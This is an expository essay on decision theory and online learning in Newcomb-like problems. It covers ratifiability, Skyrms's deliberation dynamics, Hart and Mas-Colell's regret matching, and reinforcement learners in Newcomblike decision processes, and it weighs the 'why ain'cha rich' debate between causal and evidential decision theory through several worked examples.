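Newcomb's problem has exactly one ratifiable act, but other problems have several or none. In Skyrms's Nice Demon example, an infallible predictor pays the agent 1 for Act 1 if he foresaw Act 1, 2 for Act 2 if he foresaw Act 2, and nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable. A learner that always chooses Act 1 has no swap regret, because the predictor foresaw Act 1 in every round and Act 2 would have paid nothing. Yet a learner that always chooses Act 2, as EDT recommends, earns twice as much.

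The Mean Demon instead punishes the agent for acting as predicted, with a loss of 50 for Act 1 and 100 for Act 2. An agent who does the act the demon didn't predict loses nothing, so neither act is ratifiable. A learner facing this demon has a swap regret of at least 50 a round whatever it does. Skyrms suggests that an agent who recognises such a problem may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected value.

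Skyrms also proves that an agent with enough self-knowledge must expect to choose a ratifiable act. Suppose she knows that she will receive some information, update on it and then do whatever CDT recommends, and that she knows which act it would recommend for each thing she might learn. If an act is best after each of several findings, it is also best given only that one of them occurred. When she learns which act she will choose, she learns only that one of the findings favoring it occurred, so the act is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. Skyrms assumes that she knows she will follow CDT, so his result gives a convinced one-boxer no reason to change her mind.

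The same reasoning yields a learning method. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a 1997 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra about players who forecast each other's acts and choose the best reply. The forecasts must be *calibrated*, meaning that an event forecast at 30% happens in about 30% of the rounds with that forecast. The chosen act is then best in each group of rounds with the same forecast. It is therefore best over all the rounds in which the player used it, so the player has no swap regret in the long run.

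### Deliberating in steps

Ratifiability tests a finished decision. Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Arntzenius applied to Psycho Johnny, describes how an undecided agent could reach one by comparing each act with the status quo, the average value of her acts at their present probabilities. According to Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms requires that the rule for changing the probabilities "seek the good", which involves two conditions:

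- The rule raises the probability of an act only if the act is better than the status quo.
- If any acts are better than the status quo, the rule raises their combined probability.

Pacuit, in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, gives one such rule, called Nash dynamics. Let c(a) be the amount by which act a beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new probability of a is

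p′(a) = [k × p(a) + c(a)] / [k + Σ c(b)],

where the sum runs over all acts b. The positive number k sets how cautiously the agent changes her mind.

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing. Two-boxing is worth 1 more than one-boxing whatever she believes about the opaque box, so it beats the status quo by p. The rule becomes p′ = kp/(k + p). If k = 1 and p starts at 1/2, it falls to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on towards zero. She also becomes less confident that the box is full, but this lowers the value of both acts equally.

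Harper focuses on another rule, Darwin dynamics, which multiplies the probability of each act by the act's value divided by the value of the status quo. This rule depends on the ratio of the payoffs, so the million slows it down. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing and two-boxing are at first worth 500 and 501. The agent then needs about 1,000 steps to bring her probability of one-boxing down to 1%, compared with 98 steps under Nash dynamics with k = 1.

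Caution matters more in Death in Damascus. Suppose the man starts 80% sure that he will go to Damascus and believes that Death predicts perfectly. With k = 25, his probability of going there falls to 67%, 61% and 58% in the first three steps and then approaches 50%. With k = 1, it overshoots 50% and ends up alternating between about 89% and 11% forever. An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), has this problem among its examples and suggests increasing k if the process does not reach an equilibrium.

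### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure also moves gradually towards better acts, but it relies on a record of play. The version of regret matching used in poker makes each act's probability proportional to its accumulated regret. Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure instead starts from the player's last act, j:

1. For every other act k, work out how much more the player would have earned per round by taking k every time it took j.
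2. If this average regret is positive, switch to k with probability equal to the regret divided by a fixed number μ.
3. Otherwise, repeat j.

The number μ must be large enough to leave some probability of repeating the last act. This prevents players from getting caught in a cycle. If two people trying to coordinate both switched whenever they failed to match, they could keep switching forever without matching.

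In Newcomb's problem, suppose μ = 2 and the player chooses its first act by tossing a coin. If it takes one box, its average regret for not taking both is 1, so it switches with probability 1/2 after each one-boxing round. It never switches back, because one-boxing would have earned less in every two-boxing round. The table compares the player's probability of one-boxing with that of an agent who deliberates by Nash dynamics.

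| Step or round | Nash dynamics, k = 1 | Regret matching, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Deliberation and no-regret learning both move towards two-boxing because it yields 1 more than one-boxing when the contents of the boxes are held fixed. The deliberating agent calculates this difference in expected value from her present beliefs, whereas the learner averages it over the boxes it has already faced. To collect this evidence, the learner gives up 1 in each round in which it one-boxes.

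### Nash and correlated equilibrium

When other players also deliberate or learn, their acts serve as the states. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If the strategies involve chance, the players randomise independently. Harper reports Skyrms's result that deliberation by rules that seek the good comes to rest exactly at Nash equilibria. This holds if the players' initial probabilities and rules are common knowledge, so that each player can reproduce the others' calculations.

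In Pacuit's example, Ann and Bob choose between an Indian and a French restaurant. Eating together is worth 2 to the one who gets their preferred food and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. Ann prefers Indian food but starts with only a 20% probability of choosing it, while Bob prefers French food but starts with a 90% probability of choosing Indian. If each chose the best reply to the other's starting probabilities, Ann would go to the Indian restaurant and Bob to the French one. If they deliberate gradually instead, both end up at the Indian restaurant.

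Regret matching guarantees only a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a referee draws a combination of acts from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. For example, Ann and Bob could toss a coin to decide where they both eat, and each would average 1.5. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, where they randomise independently, each would average only 2/3 because they would often eat apart.

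In a correlated equilibrium, a player told to do A learns something about what the others will do, and A must be the player's best action given that information. This is the ratifiability condition, which is why Blum and Mansour can describe a correlated equilibrium as a distribution under which every player has zero swap regret. Skyrms notes that Aumann, apparently unaware of the philosophical literature on ratifiability, used the same condition in 1987 to argue that players with common knowledge of each other's rationality must be in a correlated equilibrium.

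Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every player's average regret for replacing one act with another tends to zero. If all the players use Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, these regrets tend to zero with probability one. The record need not settle on a single equilibrium, and Hart and Mas-Colell do not expect simple learning rules to reach Nash equilibria in general. The players all see the same history, which can coordinate their acts much as the referee does.

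In Newcomb's problem, the distinction disappears if the predictor is a player who earns 1 for each correct forecast. No correlated equilibrium includes one-boxing, so the only correlated equilibrium is two-boxing with an empty opaque box. This is also the only Nash equilibrium.

A single player using the simple procedure may have regret against opponents who know and exploit it. Hart and Mas-Colell give a second procedure that protects a player from regret against any opponents. Like Blum and Mansour's construction, it uses stationary probabilities. The guarantee assumes that the players' acts in a round are independent given the history. If Death can read the player's act, this assumption fails and no procedure can eliminate swap regret.

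### Deliberating with EDT values

Skyrms's rule can also use EDT values. Huttegger explains that the outcome then depends on what happens to the correlation between the act and the contents of the box while the agent deliberates. If her probabilities of a full box stay at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, one-boxing keeps the higher EDT value, and she becomes increasingly certain that she will one-box.

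Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells thought the correlation would disappear. The predictor must rely on something that influences the agent's choice, and Eells assumed that this influence works through her beliefs and desires. An agent who knows exactly what she believes and wants then learns nothing further about the box from her act. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle", after the idea of a tickle that reveals in advance what the predictor has done. At the end of deliberation, EDT would therefore agree with CDT and recommend two-boxing.

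Skyrms showed that deliberation may never reach that point. Let d be the difference between the two conditional probabilities of a full box. One-boxing has the higher EDT value when d is above 0.001, so the agent then moves towards one-boxing. Skyrms assumed that d shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. For instance, d might be 3.2p(1 − p), which is 0.8 when she is undecided. From almost any starting point, she then becomes 99.97% sure of one-boxing and stops there, because d has fallen to 0.001 and the two acts have equal EDT value. She ends up two-boxing only if she starts at least 99.97% sure of it.

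Huttegger objects that Skyrms ties the loss of correlation to certainty about an act, although deliberation may end in indecision. In Huttegger's model, the conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever the agent is inclined to do, and the correlation never returns once it has gone. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but the difference d between these probabilities eventually falls below 0.001 and stays there, so she ends up certain of two-boxing. Huttegger describes this reconciliation of evidential and causal decision theory as modest and says that conflicts remain if the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

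Even so, the model makes EDT and CDT agree by assuming that deliberation removes the correlation. A committed one-boxer can reply that a predictor good enough to foresee the whole deliberation will still leave the box empty for anyone who ends up two-boxing. The Nice Demon case is also a problem for this kind of reconciliation. As the agent approaches certainty of Act 1, the CDT value of Act 2 falls to zero while its EDT value stays at 2. Skyrms used this case to prove that no coherent model of deliberation with continuously changing conditional probabilities can make the two theories agree from every starting point.

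### Learners that value acts

Ratifiability also limits what common reinforcement learning algorithms can learn. Bell and colleagues study this in *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are worth 10 and 5, and the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. The policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so always one-boxing is the best policy, although two-boxing is the better act for every p.

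Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which estimate each act's reward and favour the act with the highest estimate. An *ε-greedy* learner chooses that act except with a small probability ε, when it tries another. A *softmax* learner chooses act *a* with probability proportional to e^(Q(*a*)/β), where Q(*a*) is its estimate for *a* and β is a "temperature". At high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly at random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the act with the highest estimate.

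Their main theorem concerns learners that eventually choose only acts with the highest estimates, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles. Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on one-boxing while still occasionally trying two-boxing, its estimates would approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, and it would switch. If it settled on two-boxing, the estimates would approach 0 and 5, and it would stay. It can therefore settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5 a round, although the best policy, one-boxing, earns 10.

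The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, an agent that chooses the first of two acts with probability p receives −100(p − 1/2)² for either act, plus 1 if it takes the first. The best policy is p = 0.505, which yields about 0.5. Since the first act always yields 1 more than the second, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which yields −24.

The theorem about Newcomb's problem depends on continued exploration. Without it, a learner may settle on any policy that is *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the acts the policy uses are equally good. Every policy that uses only one act meets this condition, including constant one-boxing. A learner that starts by one-boxing, receives a payoff of 10 and never tries anything else has no reason to change.

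### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner always favours one city, so it can't approach this policy as ε shrinks. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which even a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy gives each act a probability of 1/3, but when the learner is near that policy, its estimates move it away.

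Their simulations use a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the best policy and earns about 6.7. They lowered a softmax learner's temperature in round n as n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the learner's final estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5, since a learner that always went there would estimate it at 5.

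The learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy if it cooled slowly enough. The curve of success rates had a kink at α = 0.5, where the temperature after 5,000 rounds is about 0.014. At α = 0.3, the cooling rate in the single run plotted, the temperature is still about 0.078. Like Skyrms's k, the cooling rate matters because an agent that commits too quickly may miss the equilibrium.

Slow cooling did not seem to help in a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the learner. In five runs with a softmax learner, the policy did not settle. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner (ε = 0.01), the policy swung between the acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither learner can settle in this game.

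Even if a learner's policy never settles, the share of rounds in which it chooses each act may still settle. For learners whose exploration dies out, Bell and colleagues prove that all acts whose shares settle above zero must yield the same reward when the learner commits to them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, committing to one-boxing yields a reward of 10 and committing to two-boxing yields 5, so only one of these acts can have a share that settles above zero, but their conditions don't determine which.

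An ε-greedy learner that values each act at its average past payoff can take one box most of the time. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the learner starts by favouring one-boxing, which nearly always pays 10. When it happens to try two-boxing, the predictor still expects one-boxing, so the learner usually receives 15. These trials eventually push its estimate for two-boxing above 10, and it begins to favour two-boxing. The predictor then usually leaves the box empty, and one or two payoffs of 5 bring the estimate back down. In the long run this learner takes one box in about 98% of rounds and earns about 9.9 a round, but its swap regret is about 4.9. If it had started by favouring two-boxing, it would have continued to do so and earned about 5.05 a round.

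This does not contradict the main theorem, because the learner's policy keeps switching. The learner's estimate for two-boxing averages payoffs from rounds in which the predictor made different predictions, and the resulting error happens to keep it one-boxing. A designer could hardly rely on this, since the outcome depends on which act the learner favours first.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. Two later methods, both from 2026, follow this approach. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues and Arora's algorithm for policy regret compare policies instead of acts. BRIAs, by contrast, judge recommendations by the rewards of individual tests.

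### One choice without data

A learner's frequencies are informative only after many rounds, but an agent deliberates before a single choice and needs no record of play. To adopt the learner's frequencies as her beliefs, she has to assume that her case resembles the recorded rounds.

The two processes also obtain information differently. Harper quotes Skyrms's remark that in deliberation "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information." In one version of Skyrms's model, the agent treats each step of deliberation as if it were an observed round. She identifies the best act, counts it as having occurred once more, and estimates each act's probability as (n + 1)/(N + m), where n is the act's count so far, N the number of steps so far and m the number of acts. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing is best at every step, so the probability of one-boxing falls from 1/2 to 1/3,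 1/4 and so on, as in Nash dynamics with k = 1. Because these occurrences are imaginary, they show where her reasoning leads but add no evidence about the predictor's accuracy.

One also cannot always treat a step of deliberation as learning only about one's own act. If an agent learned only that she had become more likely to do A, her probabilities for other people's acts given A should stay the same. Harper tests this on a game in which two players deliberate by Darwin dynamics. Two successive steps fit this account only if one of the conditional probabilities is 1.2, which is impossible. The players learn from each other's calculations as well as from changes in their own inclinations.

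Mistakes also have different consequences in deliberation and in learning. A deliberating agent can lean towards one-boxing for a hundred steps without losing anything, because she receives only the payoff of her final act. A learner receives a payoff in every round, and it profits from hesitating if the predictor reads its policy, as Hedge did. An agent whose deliberation ends in two-boxing gains nothing from having hesitated if the predictor foresees where her deliberation will end.

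## Whether a learner without regret is rich

Against a perfect predictor, a learner that always takes both boxes has no external regret but earns only 1 a round, while one that always takes one box earns 1000. Oesterheld and colleagues objected to regret partly because of gaps like this, which one-boxers regard as evidence against two-boxing. One-boxers made this argument long before anyone applied it to learners, and causal theorists have tried to use it against EDT.

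### The argument from riches

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of the argument by Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

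Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Two-boxers accept the figures but deny that they show anything about rationality, because the two groups faced different boxes. Those who won a million were choosing between a million and a million plus a thousand, while those who won a thousand were choosing between nothing and a thousand. Lewis (1981) writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. He quotes the moral Gibbard and Harper drew in 1978, that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded" to "rewarded", since the money is in place before anyone acts.

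Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must also accept that riches prove nothing. They would have to if a predictor could enrich people for violating EDT. Suppose a predictor announces that he will fill the opaque box only for people who make a choice EDT condemns. If EDT condemned two-boxing, two-boxers would find the box full, and EDT would recommend two-boxing after all. If it condemned one-boxing, the same reasoning would make it recommend one-boxing. If it condemned neither, the box would always be empty and two-boxing would be better by 1, so EDT would condemn one-boxing after all. No such predictor is therefore possible. An evidentialist can consistently hold that foreseeable riches are a mark of rationality, and a causal theorist can consistently deny it. Lewis calls this a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also argues that the argument ends in deadlock, and that a newer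 variant by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not break it.

### Three measures of riches

The claim that one-boxing "does better" could refer to total earnings, to earnings compared with what the boxes offered (external regret), or to earnings compared with the best constant policy (policy regret). With an act-reading predictor who is right 90% of the time, the averages per round are:

| | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
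|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 101 | 0 | 799 |

The last column assumes that if the learner had acted differently, the forecast would have matched that act with the same accuracy. A causal theorist denies this for any single round.

High total earnings alone don't show that an agent chooses well. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box every month and makes about 1000 each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and makes about 1. Blue is rich but loses 1 a month by leaving the transparent box, and nobody would take her wealth as evidence that she chooses well. Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor looks for some property of the brain that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers are rich because they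 have that property.

Policy regret, however, already distinguishes the two cases. The observer would have treated Blue and Green the same whatever they did, so Blue has a policy regret of 1 and Green has none. EDT gives the same result, because people who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from their choice. But the agent in Newcomb's problem does not know in advance whether she has the property the predictor looks for, and her choice is evidence about it. A one-boxer can therefore reject the comparison, though only by relying on the view that such evidence is a reason to act.

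Two-boxers need external regret, and Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a measure of this kind in a dialogue between Chloe, a two-boxer, and Erica, a one-boxer. Chloe imagines the long run of rounds she should expect if she always makes a given choice. Her *loss* is what the alternative would have earned in those rounds minus what her choice earned. With two acts, this is the external regret of a constant act, except that it can be negative. Chloe compares one-boxers to heirs, whose fortunes are no evidence that they invest wisely. Erica replies that she should get credit for the millions, because leaving the thousands behind is what sets her long run apart. Chloe points out that the predictor could make all its forecasts before the first round, and nothing Erica did afterwards would change how much money was on offer. Erica grants this but thinks it is enough that her choices are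 evidence of the millions, and the dialogue ends without agreement.

In another of Gallow's games, Chloe's measure leads her to earn half as much as Erica. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. An agent who always takes X earns $10 on average and would have earned $20 from Y, a loss of $10. An agent who always takes Y earns $20 and would have averaged $90 from X, a loss of $70. Chloe takes X because its loss is smaller, while Erica takes Y.

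A learner that mixes the two does only slightly better. If it takes X in a share x of the rounds, it earns an average of 20 − 10x dollars per round. X contains the money in a share 0.9 − 0.8x of the rounds, so always taking X would have earned 90 − 80x from the same envelopes, and always taking Y would have earned 20. External regret is therefore the larger of 70 − 70x and 10x. Its minimum is 8.75, at x = 7/8, where the learner earns $11.25. No learner can eliminate its regret in this game, and the learner with the least regret earns little more than half of what constant Y earns.

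Learning theory does not determine which measure to use. Its theorems establish which algorithms have low external regret and which have low policy regret, but this is a reason to use an algorithm only for someone who already wants that kind of regret to be low. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that the disagreement is about what counts as facing the same choice. If a host serves fine food to known followers of CDT and rotten meat to known followers of EDT, the better meals are not evidence for CDT, because the guests had different menus. Schwarz compares only people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed compares people who have the same information. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his method without assuming what he wants to prove, and thinks that Ahmed can't either.

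Philosophers also dispute whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get more. In *Frankfurt cases*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced, someone would force an agent to act in a certain way if she were about to do anything else, but she acts that way of her own accord, so he never intervenes. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that people who think such an agent has no opportunity to do otherwise can't use the two-boxers' defence. This argument doesn't apply to two-boxers who deny that the agent lacks that opportunity.

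### Envying another agent's choice

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) thinks that rational agents should win and should never envy someone else merely for their choice. One may reasonably envy another person's genes if a predictor rewards genes, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. On this view, a two-boxer who wishes she had reasoned like a one-boxer should change how she reasons. He warns against calling someone the winner when another agent has the money. People who refuse to jump off a cliff do better than people who jump, and it would be odd to call their refusal an unfair advantage.

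Joyce describes Rachel, who takes the thousand, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene. Joyce argues that Rachel wants Irene's options, and that wanting them is compatible with thinking that everyone should take the thousand. Yudkowsky replies that Irene has these options only because of how she is disposed to choose.

Rachel's wish is a form of policy regret in which the alternatives are other ways of reasoning. As with Pruss's Tamara, causal theorists can accept that Rachel's disposition cost her a fortune and still think she was right to take the thousand. They can also agree with Yudkowsky that an AI able to rewrite itself would become a one-boxer if it foresaw the problem before the prediction was made.

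*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* supports them with the example of someone who is rewarded whenever she believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. She has a reason to want to be a poor reasoner, but the arguments are still fallacious. Yudkowsky can answer that this reward depends on how she thinks, whereas the predictor's reward depends only on what she will choose. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that an act is rational whenever the disposition behind it is profitable.

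### The baseball bets

Arntzenius tries to answer the argument from riches with a case in which followers of EDT are predictably poorer. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. For each game she must choose one of two bets, with payoffs in dollars:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
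| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

Always backing the Yankees earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 a game, and always backing the Red Sox loses 0.7. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of the games and of Mary's choices announces whether she will win or lose. If she hears that she will win, then under EDT the Yankees bet is worth 1 and the Red Sox bet is worth 2. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −2 and −1. Mary therefore backs the Red Sox every time and loses 0.7 a game. Her external regret is 1.4 a game, because always backing the Yankees would have earned that much more on the same games.

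A learner that keeps separate averages for the two announcements makes the same choices. After "you will win", its bets on the Yankees have always paid 1 and its bets on the Red Sox have always paid 2. After "you will lose", they have paid −2 and −1, so it learns to bet on the Red Sox after either announcement. A learner that ignores the announcements finds an average of 0.7 for the Yankees and −0.7 for the Red Sox, and bets on the Yankees. The extra information makes the first learner poorer because the announcements depend on the bets. Someone who always bets on the Red Sox hears "you will lose" before 90% of the games, compared with 10% for someone who always bets on the Yankees. Statisticians call this reversal of a comparison when groups are combined Simpson's paradox.

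Someone who always backs the Yankees has no external regret if the benchmark is making the same bet every game. But when a learner receives information before each round, researchers often compare the learner with the best rule that assigns an act to each piece of information, or *context*. With the games and announcements held fixed, the best rule for this bettor is to back the Yankees after "you will win" and the Red Sox after "you will lose". That rule would have won every bet and earned 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 a game, so her regret is 0.4 a game.

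However, nobody could follow this rule with a truthful predictor. Suppose the Red Sox are going to win. If the bettor hears "you will win", she backs the Yankees and loses. If she hears "you will lose", she backs the Red Sox and wins. Either announcement would be false, so the regret of 0.4 comes from a benchmark that no bettor could have matched. Of the four possible rules, only the two that ignore the announcements always allow the predictor to tell the truth.

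Arntzenius also uses the bets, without any announcements, to argue about which states an agent should consider. Suppose Harry's states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". Backing the Red Sox pays 1 more in each, so it dominates, although it loses money in the long run. The choice of states changes external regret in the same way:

| | Always Yankees | Always Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 0.7 | −0.7 |
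| External regret, winners of the games fixed | 0 | 1.4 |
| External regret, "I win" or "I lose" fixed | 1 | 0 |

Arntzenius's explanation is that winning a bet is correlated with which bet one makes, but the result of the game is not. Let f(s) be the frequency of state s, and f(s|a) its frequency in rounds with act a. Someone who always does a earns Σₛ f(s|a)u(a, s) on average. If the states are uncorrelated with the acts, this equals Σₛ f(s)u(a, s), the average payoff used for a in calculating external regret. A learner without external regret is then at least as rich as anyone who repeats a single act. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are correlated with the act, so a learner can have no external regret and still be poor.

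Ahmed and Price argue that the case with announcements is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when one can coherently believe that effects precede their causes. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains this second objection by separating two points in time. Before the announcement, EDT does not recommend the Red Sox. Afterwards it does, but among people who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox do better. So EDT does not, at either time, recommend the bet that its follower expects to do worse.

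This reply attributes Mary's poverty to the announcements she hears, much as two-boxers defend themselves by attributing theirs to the boxes they face. Schwarz grants that Mary does not "foreseeably" do worse on Ahmed's definition, but he objects that the definition evaluates choices as EDT does, by their expected payoff conditional on the act.

The case also has a problem on the causal side. Arntzenius assumes that the causal bettor has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Suppose she has such beliefs and hears that she will lose. The Yankees will then win only if she backs the Red Sox. CDT favours the Yankees bet only if she is more than 2/3 confident that the Yankees will win, so she must be more than 2/3 confident that she will back the Red Sox. As she becomes convinced that she will back the Yankees, the Red Sox bet looks better. Wells compares this to Death in Damascus. He adds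 that if both kinds of bettor could pay a small fee to silence the predictor, both would do so and then back the Yankees, so neither would end up richer than the other.

### Boxes seen before choosing

In Arntzenius's other example, both boxes are open to view. The predictor fills the first box only for people it expects to take that box alone after seeing what is in both. Followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes whatever they saw, so they find the first box empty and leave with 1. Arntzenius calls the people who take only the full box insane. They are predictably richer than everyone else, and he concludes that being rich is no evidence of being rational.

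An evidentialist can reply that someone looking at an empty box and someone looking at a million have different information and therefore face different choices. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica says this about Fred, a contestant who left a visible thousand behind and went home with a million. This reply defends EDT, but an evidentialist who uses it can no longer argue simply from who has more money. Chloe can then ask why different information makes a comparison unfair if different box contents do not.

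A learner that keeps separate averages for each observation will take both boxes, because it compares 1000 with 1001 when the first box is full and 0 with 1 when it is empty. A learner that ignores what it sees compares about 1000 for one-boxing with about 1 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. As with the baseball bets, the learner that uses more information ends up poorer.

Policy regret supports taking only one box even when the contents of both are visible, if the benchmark includes the policy of one-boxing whatever one sees, since a constant two-boxer then has a regret of 999. A one-boxer who relies on policy regret must accept this result or exclude such policies from the benchmark. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *functional decision theory* also recommends one-boxing in this case. According to Schwarz, the theory treats the person who sees a million and the person who sees nothing as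 facing relevantly the same problem.

If looking is optional, an evidentialist will again pay to avoid it. But Wells points out that an evidentialist who pays a small fee is still richer on average than a causal theorist who looks for free, so causal theorists can't use this version to argue that EDT makes people poor.

### Equal opportunities

Wells therefore designed a game in which the predictor has no influence on the money. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for 6 or a bill for 4, in thousands of dollars. The agent can take the box for free or pay 3 for it, so paying is always worse by 3. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and then sets a light:

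- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that she will take the box for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a fee of 2 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the average payoffs before any fee are:

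| | Light on | Light off | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the box | 3 | −3.67 | −2 |
| Taking it for free | 2.67 | −4 | 1 |

EDT favours paying for the box whether the light is on or off, because someone who pays when it is on can be sure of the cheque, and someone who takes the box for free when it is off can be sure of the bill. An evidentialist who foresees this prefers to pay the fee and take the box for free, which averages −1. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and averages 1. A learner that keeps a separate average for each setting of the light would learn to pay for the box, and would lose 2 a round.

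Here the causal theorist does better on all three measures. She earns more and has no external regret. She also has no policy regret, because a different policy would have changed only the light. One-boxers who appeal to total earnings or policy regret therefore can't dismiss this result the way they dismiss external regret.

Defenders of EDT can object that the evidentialist loses only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells concedes that an evidentialist who could bind herself would do as well as the causal theorist, but points out that the causal theorist can't bind herself either and still does better. In 2020 Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair because the two agents expect to follow different theories after seeing the light, and so have different evidence at the first stage. Weatherson answers that agents in Newcomb's problem also have different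 evidence, since a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. Ahmed's standard would therefore also rule out the comparison that favours EDT in that problem.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids Ahmed's objection. A chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy, but has not seen the coin, hears her answer and guesses the result. The demon tosses a coin of his own if her answer tells him nothing or surprises him. The chooser's payoffs are:

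| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, saying "down" reveals the coin and pays 44 if the demon expected "down". Saying "up" pays an average of 34 if he expected "up", because he then has to guess how the coin landed. People who follow EDT compare these two figures and say "down", so they earn 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

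Gallow's version of CDT compares the losses from switching after tails with the prediction fixed. Switching from "up" to "down" would lower the payoff from 34 to 22, while switching from "down" to "up" would lower it only from 44 to 40. On this version, "up" is therefore the better choice, and always saying "up" averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Causal theories give different verdicts in such cases, and some give the same verdict as EDT here, so the example does not favour CDT in general. Ahmed's objection does not apply because the chooser has the same evidence after tails whichever theory she follows.

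Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 were less than 60, followers of EDT would be richer, although what either theory recommends after tails doesn't depend on that number. The average shows which theory it would have been best to adopt before the coin toss. That can't count as a test of the present choice under EDT, or under any other theory that tells an agent to consider only what can still happen.

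### Success-first theories

Others think that a theory of choice should be judged by how well an agent would have done by adopting it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the decision theorist to a researcher testing medicines, who changes one thing, the independent variable, and observes the effects. If the independent variable is the act, the forecast is held fixed, and two-boxing earns 1 more than one-boxing. If it is the agent's decision theory, the experiment starts when she adopts the theory, so the predictor responds to it, and agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more. The difference in earnings in the first experiment corresponds to external regret, and the difference in the second corresponds to policy regret with decision theories as the alternatives.

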